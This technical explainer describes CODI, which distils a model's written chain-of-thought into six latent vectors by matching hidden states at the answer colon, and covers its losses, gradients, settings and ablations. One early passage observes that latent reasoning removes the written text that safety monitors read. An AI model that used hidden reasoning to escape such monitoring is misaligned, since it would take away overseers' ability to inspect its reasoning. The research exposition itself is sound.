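# Distilling explicit chain-of-thought into hidden states by matching a model's own activations

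## Explicit reasoning, latent reasoning and distillation

Large language models answer many multi-step questions more accurately when they first write out the intermediate steps, which is called explicit chain-of-thought. This takes time because the model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In an example from Cheng and Van Durme's *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024), GPT-4o took 21.37 seconds to answer a school word problem with written reasoning and 2.81 seconds without it. Latent reasoning attempts to keep the intermediate steps without writing them out. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) defines it as deduction and computation through a model's internal continuous representations instead of token-by-token wording.

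One way to teach a model to reason in its hidden states is to train it to match its own activations from when it reasons in words. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard version of this method in *CODI*, which replaces the written steps with a few vectors. It is unclear whether a model trained this way still works through the steps or has learned only the signal that determines the final answer. The difference matters for oversight as well as engineering. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, count monitoring written reasoning among the best current safety techniques, and latent reasoning removes the text that a monitor would read.

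### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. In a transformer, the architecture of every model discussed here, these vectors pass through a stack of $L$ layers. Each layer outputs a new vector, called a hidden state or activation, at every token position. GPT-2 Small, which is common in these experiments, has 12 layers, and GPT-2 Medium has 24. After the last layer, an output head converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

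Positions exchange information through attention. At each layer the model computes a query, a key and a value from the hidden state at each position. It then scores the current position's query against the keys of all positions so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. For a single attention head,

$$a = W_V X \,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K X)^\top q}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

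where the columns of $X$ are the hidden states of the positions so far, $q$ is the current query, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices that produce keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key.

Later positions never alter earlier ones, so the model can store the keys and values it has already computed in a key-value cache and reuse them. When the model processes "The answer is:", its input at the colon is just the colon's embedding. Any information from its reasoning, written or latent, has to reach that position through the keys and values of earlier positions.

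### How a latent token is made and why it adds computation

In ordinary generation the output head reduces the last hidden state to one chosen token, and that token's embedding becomes the next input. A latent token bypasses the head: the model takes the last hidden state itself as the next input. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, write this compactly. Let $U^{(0)}$ be the embedded question and $H(U)$ the last-layer hidden state at the final position of a sequence $U$. Then for $k = 1, \dots, K$,

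$$z_k = H(U^{(k-1)}), \qquad U^{(k)} = U^{(k-1)} \oplus z_k,$$

where $\oplus$ appends a vector to the sequence. After $K$ rounds the model returns to ordinary tokens and writes the answer. Special marker tokens open and close the latent stretch. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network and a normalisation step before feeding it back.

A single pass through the model allows at most $L$ sequential layers of computation, and layer 3 cannot use a result that first appears in layer 10. Feeding the top vector back in at the bottom lets the next pass build on it with another $L$ layers. Cheng and Van Durme compare this with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a learned "pause" symbol, which the model processes all at once. Adding $m$ fillers widens the computation but leaves its depth at $L$, whereas feeding back $m$ tokens one after another allows on the order of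 $mL$ sequential operations. By their argument, a task of $D$ dependent steps needs roughly $D/L$ extra tokens. This argument is about capacity, which the model may or may not learn to use in training.

Written tokens add the same depth as latent tokens, since each one is also fed back into the first layer. But a written token passes on only which vocabulary entry was chosen, and that choice interrupts the gradient, the signal training uses to adjust the weights. A latent token passes on $d$ numbers and lets the gradient flow from an error in the answer back through every latent step. Training with latent tokens is slower, because $n$ of them require $n+1$ sequential passes.

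Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, measure fairly cleanly what the feedback contributes. They trained GPT-2 on grade-school mathematics with a schedule that gradually replaced written steps. The model solved 34.1% of the test problems when latent tokens replaced the steps and 24.1% when pause tokens did. A model trained only on questions and answers solved 16.5%, so perhaps ten points came from the feedback and the rest of the gain from the schedule. Latent tokens without the schedule gave 14.4%, no better than answering directly, so the extra depth helped only when training included some guidance from written reasoning.

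### Distillation by outputs and by activations

Distillation provides such guidance by training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Researchers usually trace it to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. The student commonly learns to match the teacher's outputs, either its text or its next-token probabilities. For reasoning, this normally means that a small model learns to write out a large model's steps, which does not shorten them.

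Matching activations avoids the words. The training loss is then a distance between hidden states of the two models, for instance the squared error

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Matching activations requires choosing which positions to compare. A trace of twenty tokens and a sequence of six latent tokens have no natural pairing, but the colon before the answer occurs in both. CODI compares activations only at that colon, using absolute rather than squared differences.

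A second difficulty arises when a question permits several traces. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone with 30 history books and 25 literature books. The teacher may write 30+25 or 25+30, and nothing in the question determines which. Squared error is then smallest at the midpoint of the two hidden states, which belongs to neither trace. Validation accuracy on school problems rose from 11.2% to 20.2% when the model could predict a mixture of several candidate vectors. The problem should be milder just before the answer, where both orders have produced 55.

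In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same network. The student would have little to learn if both also received the same input, so CODI gives them different contexts. The teacher's context contains the question, the written reasoning and the words "The answer is:". The student's context has latent tokens in place of the written reasoning. At the colon, the teacher attends to the keys and values of the written steps, and training pushes the student's activations at that position towards the teacher's.

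### A running example and two training sets

Cywinski and colleagues studied a CODI model, built on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with problems that all require three calculations. They filled 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10. In one of them a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each current member recruits 2 additional people. The expected reasoning is

$$3+5=8, \qquad 8\times 2=16, \qquad 8+16=24.$$

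Here 8 and 16 are the intermediate results and 24 is the answer. But each of the 8 members accounts for three people, so 8×3 also gives 24, without computing 16. A model can therefore answer correctly using a calculation that is not in the written trace.

Most of the training data derives from GSM8k, which has roughly 7,000 training and 1,319 test items, all grade-school word problems. Deng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to generate about 400,000 more problems in the same format, then cleaned them to produce GSM8k-Aug. The version now in general use contains only equations as reasoning. For a question about 600 employees, of whom 30% got a promotion and 10% a bonus, the trace is 600×30/100=180, 600×10/100=60, 180+60=240, 600−240=360. GSM8k-Aug-NL keeps the sentences around the calculations, as in "The total percentage given to Lucy and Sarah is 20% + 30% = 50%." Shen and colleagues count 385,620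 problems in GSM8k-Aug, with an average of 20.3 reasoning tokens, and 384,625 in GSM8k-Aug-NL, with an average of 49.0. The bare equations define intermediate results precisely, since each one follows an equals sign. But they are unusually tidy, so findings from them may not carry over to looser text.

### Earlier methods

The 2023 method of Deng and colleagues already matched activations, but used no latent tokens. A teacher model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers took one hidden state per layer along the diagonal of the grid of layers and reasoning tokens. A student learned to answer from those vectors, and an emulator learned to predict them from the question alone. The researchers then trained the two together to produce the right answer. GPT-2 Medium solved 96% of five-digit multiplications, compared with 2% for direct training, but only 22% of GSM8k problems, compared with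 17% for direct training and 44% with written steps. On GSM8k, the joint training raised validation accuracy from 9.4% to 21.9%. Before it, the emulator's predictions mapped to words resembling the teacher's steps, but afterwards they no longer did, an early sign that accuracy can improve without recognisable steps. About six months later, *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) dropped the teacher. The researchers started with a model that wrote out its reasoning and deleted tokens from the front of the trace, a few at a time, retraining as they went, until only the answer was left and the model had to do all the work in its layers. GPT-2 Small reached 99% on nine-digit multiplication and 30% on GSM8k, compared with 20% on GSM8k for the 2023 method.

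Hao and colleagues filled that gap with Coconut. It replaced whole steps in stages with two latent tokens each, six in all for GSM8k, and reached the 34.1% reported above, against 42.9% for written reasoning. Its loss covers only the remaining text, so training rewards latent tokens for helping to predict later text, not for preserving the steps they replace. Hao and colleagues also reported that one latent token could hold several candidate next steps at once, as in a breadth-first search. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* disputes this, citing a Coconut model that scored 96.6% with no latent tokens. In the same month as Coconut, Cheng and Van Durme gave latent tokens direct targets. They selected 5% or 10% of the hidden states in the teacher's trace and trained a module to generate approximations of them, feeding back a middle layer because the top layer worked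 poorly. With the 10% selection, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved 17.9% of GSM8k problems, against 8.9% with no reasoning and 31.5% with the full text. A decoder that received the true selected states lost no accuracy, which suggests that the shortfall came from imitating them imperfectly. CODI took its feedback loop from Coconut but replaced the staged removal with activation matching, which it applied at the colon instead of along the trace. Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) continue the work on matching traces in *LoRi*, which aligns whole trajectories of teacher and student hidden states in a compressed space.

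### Four grades of inheritance

Whether a student inherits the teacher's steps is easier to test as four separate claims, each stronger than the one before.

| Grade | What the latent tokens contribute | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | At most a signal that fixes the answer | Neither 8 nor 16 is present |
| Last intermediate result | The value just before the answer | 16 is present, 8 is not |
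| All intermediate results | Every value, with no dependence among them | 8 and 16 are present, but the model obtains 16 from the question independently |
| Causal sequence | Every value, each producing what follows | 8 is used to make 16, and the two together make 24 |

Only the last grade is full step structure. Looking for 8 and 16 in the latent tokens, for instance by projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary, can separate the first three grades, but separating the third from the fourth requires an intervention. Suppose an experimenter changes the stored 8 to a 9. If the steps form a causal sequence, 16 should become 18 and the answer 27. If the model computed 16 separately and merely adds the two stored values, the answer should be 25. An unchanged 24 would mean that the stored 8 had no influence. Because the shortcut 9×3 also produces 27, the experimenter has to check that the 16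 changed too.

Results so far make both ends of the scale plausible. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that Coconut and CODI models can give the same final answers on logical reasoning datasets without any latent tokens, which would put them at the lowest grade or below it. On arithmetic, Cywinski and colleagues found the first intermediate result in the third latent vector and the second in the fifth. Wei and colleagues point out that neither Coconut nor CODI specifies which latent token should encode which step. Any order among the steps must therefore come from training on the final answer, from matching activations at the colon, or from the weights the student shares with a model that writes out its reasoning.

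## Training one model to match its own explicit reasoning

CODI's training loss has one term for each of these three influences. A student loss trains the model to give the right answer after the latent tokens, a matching loss moves the student's activations at the colon towards the teacher's, and a teacher loss trains the shared weights to reason in words. Each training step runs the same network on the same problem in teacher mode and in student mode, adds the three terms and updates the weights once.

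Coconut trains a model in stages. Shen and colleagues hypothesise that Coconut performed worse than written reasoning because the model forgot what it had learned in earlier stages, so they designed CODI to train everything in a single stage.

### The teacher pass

In the running example, the teacher's input is the question about the team, the trace "3+5=8, 8×2=16", and the words "The answer is: 24". The trace leaves out the last step, 8+16=24, because CODI drops that step from the training data so that the teacher cannot copy the result from it.

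This trace comes from the dataset rather than being generated by the network, so the network can process it all in one parallel pass, predicting each token from the correct tokens before it. The student therefore later learns to match the model's activations on correct reasoning steps supplied as input.

Let $Q$ be the tokens of the question, $c$ those of the trace and $y$ those of the answer. Write $r = [c, y]$ for the trace followed by the answer, and $N_r$ for its length. The teacher loss is

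$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} = -\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r} \log P(r_i \mid Q, r_{1:i-1}),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. This is the usual cross-entropy loss. A token that the model predicts with certainty adds nothing to the sum, and one to which it gives a probability of one half adds 0.69. In the sample outputs that Shen and colleagues print, the model writes "The answer is:" itself, so $y$ presumably contains those words as well as the number.

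Shen and colleagues call this part of the training reference learning, because a model has to be able to reason in words before it can compress that ability into latent tokens. In CODI both kinds of learning start with the first update, so the early targets come from a teacher that has barely trained. But with the 8 and 16 already written, the teacher has only one addition left to do at the colon, so its targets should become informative well before it can write a good trace unaided.

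### The student pass

The student's input begins with the question and a start marker, whose embedding the model learns. Let $s_1$ be the last-layer hidden state at the start marker. A small network, the projection, turns it into the first latent token. For each latent token $k$,

$$z_k = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 s_k + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned $d \times d$ matrices and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned vectors. GELU acts on each coordinate separately, keeping large positive values and suppressing negative ones. Layer normalisation rescales the vector to mean zero and variance one, then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate.

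Shen and colleagues added the projection to help the model distinguish latent tokens from ordinary ones. The normalisation also stops the vectors from growing as the model feeds them back. At GPT-2 Small's width of 768, the projection adds about 1.2 million parameters.

The model takes $z_1$ as its next input and produces a new last-layer state $s_2$, which the projection turns into $z_2$, and so on up to $z_6$. Unlike the written trace, these vectors do not exist before the pass begins, so the model has to produce them one after another even in training, using the key-value cache. $z_6$ is followed by a learned end marker and then the answer text, "The answer is: 24".

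The numbering of these states can easily lead to off-by-one errors when comparing papers. The model produces seven last-layer states before the end marker, one at the start marker and one at each of the six latent tokens. The state at the start marker becomes $z_1$, the state at $z_1$ becomes $z_2$, and so on, but the state at $z_6$ never becomes an input. When Shen and colleagues print readings of these states, they label each by the position where it arises. The state that becomes $z_1$ is therefore labeled as the start marker, and the state labeled $z_1$ is the one that becomes $z_2$.

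The student loss has the same form as the teacher loss but covers only the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = -\frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{i=1}^{N_y} \log P(y_i \mid Q, Z, y_{1:i-1}),$$

where $Z = (z_1, \dots, z_6)$ and $N_y$ is the number of answer tokens. Each loss averages over its own tokens, so the same answer token counts for more here. With a 15-token trace and a 5-token answer, it has a weight of 1/20 in the teacher loss and 1/5 in the student loss. The latent tokens themselves have no targets, and the model may put anything in them that lowers the losses further on.

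### The comparison at the colon

Let $h_T^l$ and $h_S^l$ be the teacher's and student's hidden states at the colon after layer $l$, each a vector of $d$ numbers, and let $L$ be the number of layers. The matching loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\big|\,\mathrm{sg}[h_{T,j}^{l}] - h_{S,j}^{l}\,\big|}{\sigma_l},$$

where $j$ runs over the coordinates, $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient and $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the teacher's colon states at layer $l$ across the current batch. The complete training loss is

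$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}},$$

with fixed weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

Shen and colleagues apply a stop-gradient to the teacher's hidden state, which leaves its value unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. The matching loss therefore only moves the student's state towards the teacher's. Without the stop-gradient, training could also reduce the loss by moving the teacher's state towards the student's. The teacher could then come to rely less on the written trace, which would discard the information that distillation should transfer.

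Comparing every layer gives the student more training signal than comparing only the top one. A mismatch at layer 3 produces a correction there without first passing down through the layers above. But hidden states are much larger at some layers than at others, and those layers would dominate a plain average. Dividing by $\sigma_l$ expresses each difference relative to how much the teacher's states vary at that layer.

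The formula above averages over the $d$ coordinates. The equation in *CODI* doesn't specify whether to sum or average them, but the Python sketch in its appendix calls a standard PyTorch function that averages by default. A sum would be 768 times larger for GPT-2 Small, so a published value of $\gamma$ is hard to interpret without knowing which was used.

GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each absolute position in the text, and the colon usually comes later after a written trace than after six latent tokens and two markers. Unless the implementation gives both colons the same position number, a small part of the difference between their hidden states comes from position rather than reasoning.

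### The matching loss by hand

In this invented example, a model has two layers and three-dimensional hidden states, and a batch contains two questions, A and B. At the colon, the teacher's layer-1 states are $(4, 0, -2)$ for A and $(0, -2, 0)$ for B. These six numbers have mean 0 and mean square 4, so $\sigma_1 = 2$. The layer-2 states are $(0, 40, -20)$ for A and $(-20, 0, 0)$ for B, so $\sigma_2 = 20$. The comparison for question A is as follows.

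| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (4, 0, −2) | (0, 40, −20) |
| Student | (2, 1, −2) | (10, 40, −15) |
| Absolute difference | (2, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 5) |
| Mean difference | 1 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 20 |
| Scaled difference | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The matching loss for question A is $(0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375$. Without the division it would be $(1+5)/2 = 3$, and layer 2 would account for five-sixths of it. With the division, layer 1 accounts for two-thirds, which is reasonable because the student's error relative to the teacher's usual variation is larger in that layer.

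The slope of the loss with respect to one coordinate of the student's state is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}}{\partial h_{S,j}^{l}} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(h_{S,j}^{l} - h_{T,j}^{l})}{L\, d\, \sigma_l},$$

counting only the direct effect of that coordinate. At layer 1 this gives $(-\tfrac{1}{12}, +\tfrac{1}{12}, 0)$. Training moves against the slope, so it raises the first coordinate from 2 towards 4, lowers the second from 1 towards 0 and leaves the third alone. The first coordinate is twice as far off as the second, but both receive a push of the same size, because an absolute difference has a constant slope. At layer 2 the slopes are $(+\tfrac{1}{120}, 0, +\tfrac{1}{120})$.

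The Python sketch uses a different distance, smooth L1. With PyTorch's default settings, this is half the square of any difference below 1 and the absolute difference minus one half for anything larger, so its gradient shrinks as the student gets close to the target. The text of *CODI* describes dividing the hidden states by the standard deviation before computing the loss, whereas the sketch computes the loss first and then divides it. Both orders give the same result with absolute differences, but not with smooth L1. In the invented example, dividing the states first gives 0.130, and dividing the loss afterwards gives 0.283.

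As written, the sketch also uses a single standard deviation across all layers. This would shrink the total loss, but layer 2 would still account for five-sixths of it, as with plain L1, so the imbalance that Shen and colleagues describe would remain. The per-layer version in their text is better to implement.

### Which parameters the gradient reaches

| Loss | Shared weights, through the teacher pass | Shared weights, through the student pass | Projection and marker embeddings |
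|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Yes | No | No |
| Student | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching | No, because of the stop-gradient | Yes | Yes |

The sketch omits the stop-gradient, so copying it as printed would change the "No" in the last row to "Yes". The standard deviation also needs a stop-gradient because it depends on the teacher's states.

Even with the stop-gradient, the matching loss affects the teacher indirectly because the two modes share weights. An update that moves the student's states also moves the teacher's states at the next step, so the target drifts throughout training. The teacher loss keeps the target useful by training the teacher's state at the colon to predict 24 from the written 8 and 16.

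Using one network for both modes also avoids training a separate teacher beforehand. Shen and colleagues note that holding two models during training would double the memory required.

### The long way back through six latent tokens

The student can only correct its state at the colon by changing what earlier positions supply, so training has to work out how each latent token should change. Let $\ell = \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$ and let $g_k$ be the total gradient of $\ell$ with respect to $z_k$. Then

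$$g_k = \left.\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}\right|_{\text{direct}} + \sum_{j=k+1}^{6} \left(\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial z_k}\right)^{\!\top} g_j .$$

The direct term covers the effect of $z_k$ on the end marker and the answer text, which attend to its keys and values. The sum covers its effect on later latent tokens, with each derivative holding the latent tokens in between fixed. The sum is empty for $z_6$, the last latent token. Training computes $g_6$, uses it to find $g_5$, and continues back to $g_1$. At each step the gradient passes through the projection and the layers that produced the next latent token. A single update to the shared weights sums the contributions from all these passes.

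The longest route goes through every latent token in turn. In a 12-layer GPT-2, it covers seven passes, or 84 layers, and six projections before it reaches the bottom layer at the start marker. Gradients can shrink or grow along the way, which makes long chains hard to train. As a hypothetical example, if each hop between neighbouring latent tokens halved the gradient, the five hops from $z_6$ to $z_1$ would reduce it to 1/32 of its original size. If each hop multiplied it by 1.5, it would end up 7.6 times larger.

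CODI applies no loss to the latent tokens, so the training signal for the first one has to come from six or more positions away. Shen and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect the difficulty to grow on problems that need more latent tokens.

The direct term provides a shorter route, since the colon token can attend to $z_1$ without going through the other five latent tokens. This route trains $z_1$ to hold something that helps when the model writes the answer. Only the routes through later latent tokens train it to hold something those tokens can use. If $z_1$ held the 8, the short route could train it to make the 8 available for the final sum 8+16. Learning to use that 8 to make the 16 would depend on the longer routes, where the signal is less reliable.

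### Published settings

Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with LoRA, a method that freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a smaller correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r} B A,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $a$ is a scaling constant. They set the rank $r$ to 128 and $a$ to 32, so the model adds a quarter of the product $BA$. For a 768×768 matrix the correction has 196,608 trainable numbers, a third of the original's 589,824. That is a large correction by LoRA's standards, and it gives a small model considerable room to change.

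| Setting | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Latent tokens | 6 | 6 |
| LoRA rank | 128 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.0008 |
| Passes over the data (epochs) | 40 | 10 |
| Effective batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Weights on teacher and student losses (α, β) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Weight on matching loss (γ) | 1 | 20 |
| Time on one 80 GB A100 GPU | about 36 hours | about 48 hours |

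Both runs used the AdamW optimiser and bfloat16 precision. The learning rate rose linearly over the first 3% of updates and then fell along a cosine curve. One epoch on the 385,620 problems of GSM8k-Aug takes about 3,000 updates. If the reported hours refer to that dataset, GPT-2 would make about 120,000 updates at roughly 1.1 seconds each, and Llama about 30,000 at roughly 5.7 seconds each.

Shen and colleagues set $\gamma$ twenty times higher for Llama because its matching loss was much smaller in magnitude, so the larger value does not mean that matching matters more there. Anyone adapting the method to another model should log the three losses separately before choosing $\gamma$, since a value of 1 can leave the matching term with almost no influence.

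Shen and colleagues published CODI at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in November 2025 and released its code. The README resolves some of the uncertainties above, but others require checking the training scripts. The distance can be L1, squared or smooth L1. Other options switch off the projection, its layer normalisation or the division by the standard deviation. The README describes this division as applying to the loss, as in the sketch. Another option restores the last step of the trace, and a length limit discards long training examples.

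The README also lists an option that fixes a known bug in the attention mask, the table that controls which positions the model may attend to. Shen and colleagues advise leaving the fix off by default, so a new implementation with a correct mask may not reproduce their results exactly. For tests on an existing model, starting from their released GPT-2 and Llama checkpoints is safer.

### The training step in pseudocode

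The version below follows the text of *CODI* for the stop-gradient, the absolute difference and the per-layer scaling, and the sketch for how the latent loop starts.

```
for each batch of (question, trace, answer):
    # trace omits its last step; answer = "The answer is: 24"

    # Teacher mode: one parallel pass
    T = model(question + trace + answer)
    loss_teacher = cross_entropy(T, targets = trace + answer)
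    for each layer l:
        target[l] = stop_gradient(T.hidden[l] at colon)
        sigma[l]  = standard deviation of target[l] over the batch

    # Student mode: latent tokens one at a time
    s, cache = model(question + start_marker)
    for k = 1 to 6:
        z = layer_norm(W2 * gelu(W1 * s + b1) + b2)
        s, cache = model(z, cache)      # s = new last-layer state
    S = model(end_marker + answer, cache)
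    loss_student = cross_entropy(S, targets = answer)

    # Compare the two colons
    for each layer l:
        gap[l] = mean(abs(target[l] - S.hidden[l] at colon)) / sigma[l]
    loss_match = mean of gap[l] over all layers

    loss = alpha * loss_teacher + beta * loss_student + gamma * loss_match
    backpropagate loss through all student passes and the teacher pass
    update LoRA weights, projection and marker embeddings
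```

The loop must keep the cache connected to the gradient computation. Many libraries treat the cache as only for generating text, and an implementation that detaches it would cut the direct gradient paths from the colon back to the latent tokens. The model would still produce answers, but the student and matching losses could no longer train those tokens.

### Inference

Inference does not use the teacher pass, the trace or the matching loss. The software gives the model the question and the start marker, runs the latent loop six times, inserts the end marker and lets the model write the answer as ordinary text. The model does not control when the loop ends, so a one-step problem and a five-step problem both get six latent tokens. The released code lets the user choose a different number at inference from the one used in training.

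The start marker also selects the mode. If the software leaves it out, the same model can write out its reasoning in words, as the teacher loss trained it to do.

The latent reasoning takes up eight positions, including the two markers. When Shen and colleagues timed the model on an A100, one problem at a time, it ran about 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning when the training traces were bare equations, and 5.9 times as fast when they were full sentences.

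## Choosing the teacher, the training trace and the matched position

Shen and colleagues tested several of CODI's design choices on GPT-2, changing one at a time and measuring accuracy on GSM8k. For comparison, GPT-2 solved 44.1% of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

| Version | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.7% | |
| Separate teacher trained alongside, student also learns to write reasoning | 42.7% | −1.0 |
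| No projection | 42.5% | −1.2 |
| Separate frozen teacher, student also learns to write reasoning | 42.2% | −1.5 |
| Final step kept in the trace | 31.7% | −12.0 |
| Separate frozen teacher, student learns only to answer | 27.1% | −16.6 |
| No matching loss | 24.5% | −19.2 |
| No reasoning | 19.1% | −24.6 |

The 43.7% comes from a single run, and the ablations have no error bars, so they are probably single runs too. Suppose two versions disagree on a fifth of the test problems, about 264, and each is equally likely to be right on any of them. Their scores would typically differ by about $\sqrt{264} \approx 16$ problems, or 1.2 points, by chance alone. Retraining with a different random seed would add more variation. The four large drops are far outside this range, but the order of the top four versions could easily change in a second run.

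In *Learning When to Stop*, Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) rebuilt CODI on Llama 3.2 1B and found that training often diverged partway through, and they had to restart from an earlier checkpoint. They give no figures for how often this happened and can't rule out that a difference between their code and the original caused it. But if CODI is generally this unstable, a low score from a single run may be partly due to unstable training as well as the change being tested.

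### Shared weights or a separate teacher

Shen and colleagues give two reasons for using one network as both teacher and student. First, it creates a warm-up effect. Both modes start from the same weights, so the targets become harder as the student improves, whereas a fully trained teacher produces targets that an untrained student can't yet match. Second, separate networks may represent the same information differently, so a given coordinate may not have the same role in both.

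The ablations support these reasons only weakly. Accuracy fell to 27.1% with a separate frozen teacher, but the student was also no longer trained to write out reasoning. Restoring that training raised accuracy to 42.2%. Training the separate teacher alongside the student gave 42.7%, so warm-up added half a point and sharing weights added one more, both within the noise. Most of the apparent benefit of sharing came from the student learning to write out reasoning.

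Four of the results form a rough two-by-two comparison:

| | Student learns only to answer | Student also learns to write reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | 19.1% | 24.5% |
| Matching to a frozen teacher | 27.1% | 42.2% |

Matching alone adds 8.0 points and learning to write reasoning alone adds 5.4, but together they add 23.1, much more than their sum. The comparison is imperfect because the model in the top left corner has no latent tokens, but each ingredient seems to depend on the other. Shen and colleagues report that the model trained without matching still wrote good reasoning but treated latent reasoning as an unrelated task. The student trained with matching but not to write reasoning produced latent tokens that didn't decode to anything meaningful.

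In *OneSearch-V2*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared teachers in a very different setting, product search on the Chinese platform Kuaishou. Their model generates a five-token code that identifies a product. The teacher's input includes keywords about what the shopper probably wants, which are left out of the student's input. The researchers measured how often a product the shopper clicked was among the model's top ten.

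| Teacher | Clicked product in top ten |
|---|---|
| Same weights as the student | 23.98% |
| Separate, trained alongside | 23.48% |
| Moving average of the student's weights | 23.17% |
| No distillation | 22.66% |

Shared weights came first here too. These versions appear to match output probabilities rather than activations, so the advantage can't come from aligned coordinates.

A separate teacher therefore seems workable as long as the student also learns to write reasoning. But the separate teachers in Shen and colleagues' tests were presumably other copies of GPT-2 that started from the same pretrained weights. The ablations don't cover a larger teacher, which would have longer hidden states, so the student would need a learned map between the two sizes before they could be compared.

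### Deleting the final step

In the running example, CODI drops the step 8+16=24 from the trace so that the teacher can't copy the answer. If that step stayed in, the teacher could lower its loss by copying, and its state at the colon might contain the 24 but little about the 8 or the 16.

When the trace omits the last step, the teacher has to retrieve the 8 and the 16 at the colon and add them. The matching loss covers every layer, so the targets for the lower layers can include the two operands before the sum appears in higher layers. Keeping the last step lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%, and Shen and colleagues take this as support for the copying explanation.

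Keeping the last step may make the student's task harder, instead of or in addition to making the target less informative. When the teacher copies a finished 24, the student can imitate that lookup only if its latent tokens already hold the 24, so it has to fit all three calculations into six latent tokens. With the step deleted, the student can do the last addition at the colon, as the teacher does. Training with the step kept and more latent tokens would help to separate the two effects, since the extra tokens should reduce only the difficulty of the task.

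Deletion also makes the model's own written reasoning stop one step short of the answer. A one-step problem has no trace left, so the teacher sees only the question and the answer prompt, and matching can teach the student nothing beyond answering directly. Deletion doesn't prevent copying if the answer appears earlier in the trace, for instance in a check that 8×3=24. Ning and colleagues point out that removing every mention of the answer may be impractical for longer reasoning such as mathematical proofs.

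### Why the colon

Shen and colleagues chose the colon partly because of work by Orgad and colleagues (2025), who found that the hidden state just before an answer encodes far more than the output probabilities reveal. They add an argument about attention. If the softmax and the scaling factor are left out, a head's output at the colon is a sum over earlier positions, which splits into two parts:

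$$a \approx \sum_{i \in Q,P} v_i\,(k_i^\top q) \;+\; \sum_{i \in R} v_i\,(k_i^\top q).$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $P$ is the answer prompt, $R$ is the written reasoning, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value at position $i$, and $q$ is the query at the colon. The second sum is the shift that the reasoning adds. The student can learn to reproduce this shift by reducing the distance between its state and the teacher's.

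With the softmax restored, the weights must sum to one, so attention to the reasoning reduces attention to everything else. For the same query, keys and values, the exact relation is

$$a = (1-w)\,a_{Q,P} + w\,a_R,$$

where $w$ is the share of attention on the reasoning, and $a_{Q,P}$ and $a_R$ are the outputs the head would give if it attended only to that part. The reasoning still changes the state at the colon in a way the student could learn. But the same derivation holds for "The", "answer" and "is", so it doesn't single out the colon. What distinguishes the colon is that the model predicts the first token of the answer there.

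This is also its main weakness. If the answer is −12, the model only has to predict a minus sign at the colon and can predict the 12 at the next position. Shen and colleagues found that removing problems with negative answers improved performance. Ning and colleagues also removed about 1,600 such problems. The same difficulty could affect any answer that takes several tokens. Llama 3, for instance, splits long numbers into groups of at most three digits, so the state at the colon may contain little information about the later groups.

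The product codes in *OneSearch-V2* are an extreme case because they all have five tokens, running from a broad category to fine detail. When Chen and colleagues tried CODI-style matching at one position, the clicked product was in the top ten 22.69% of the time, almost the same as the 22.66% without distillation. Matching output probabilities at all five positions gave 23.98%. They suggest that supervision at a single token is too sparse. The keywords also added little, since a model trained and tested with them reached only 23.27%. But that can't fully explain why CODI-style matching failed to help, because output matching gained more from the same keywords.

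### Other positions

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the answer prompt is arbitrary, and in the published abstract they refer only to "a designated token". *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) replaces the colon with a special token that marks the boundary before the answer. This gives every problem the same matched position without relying on a phrase, but one state still has to carry an answer of several tokens.

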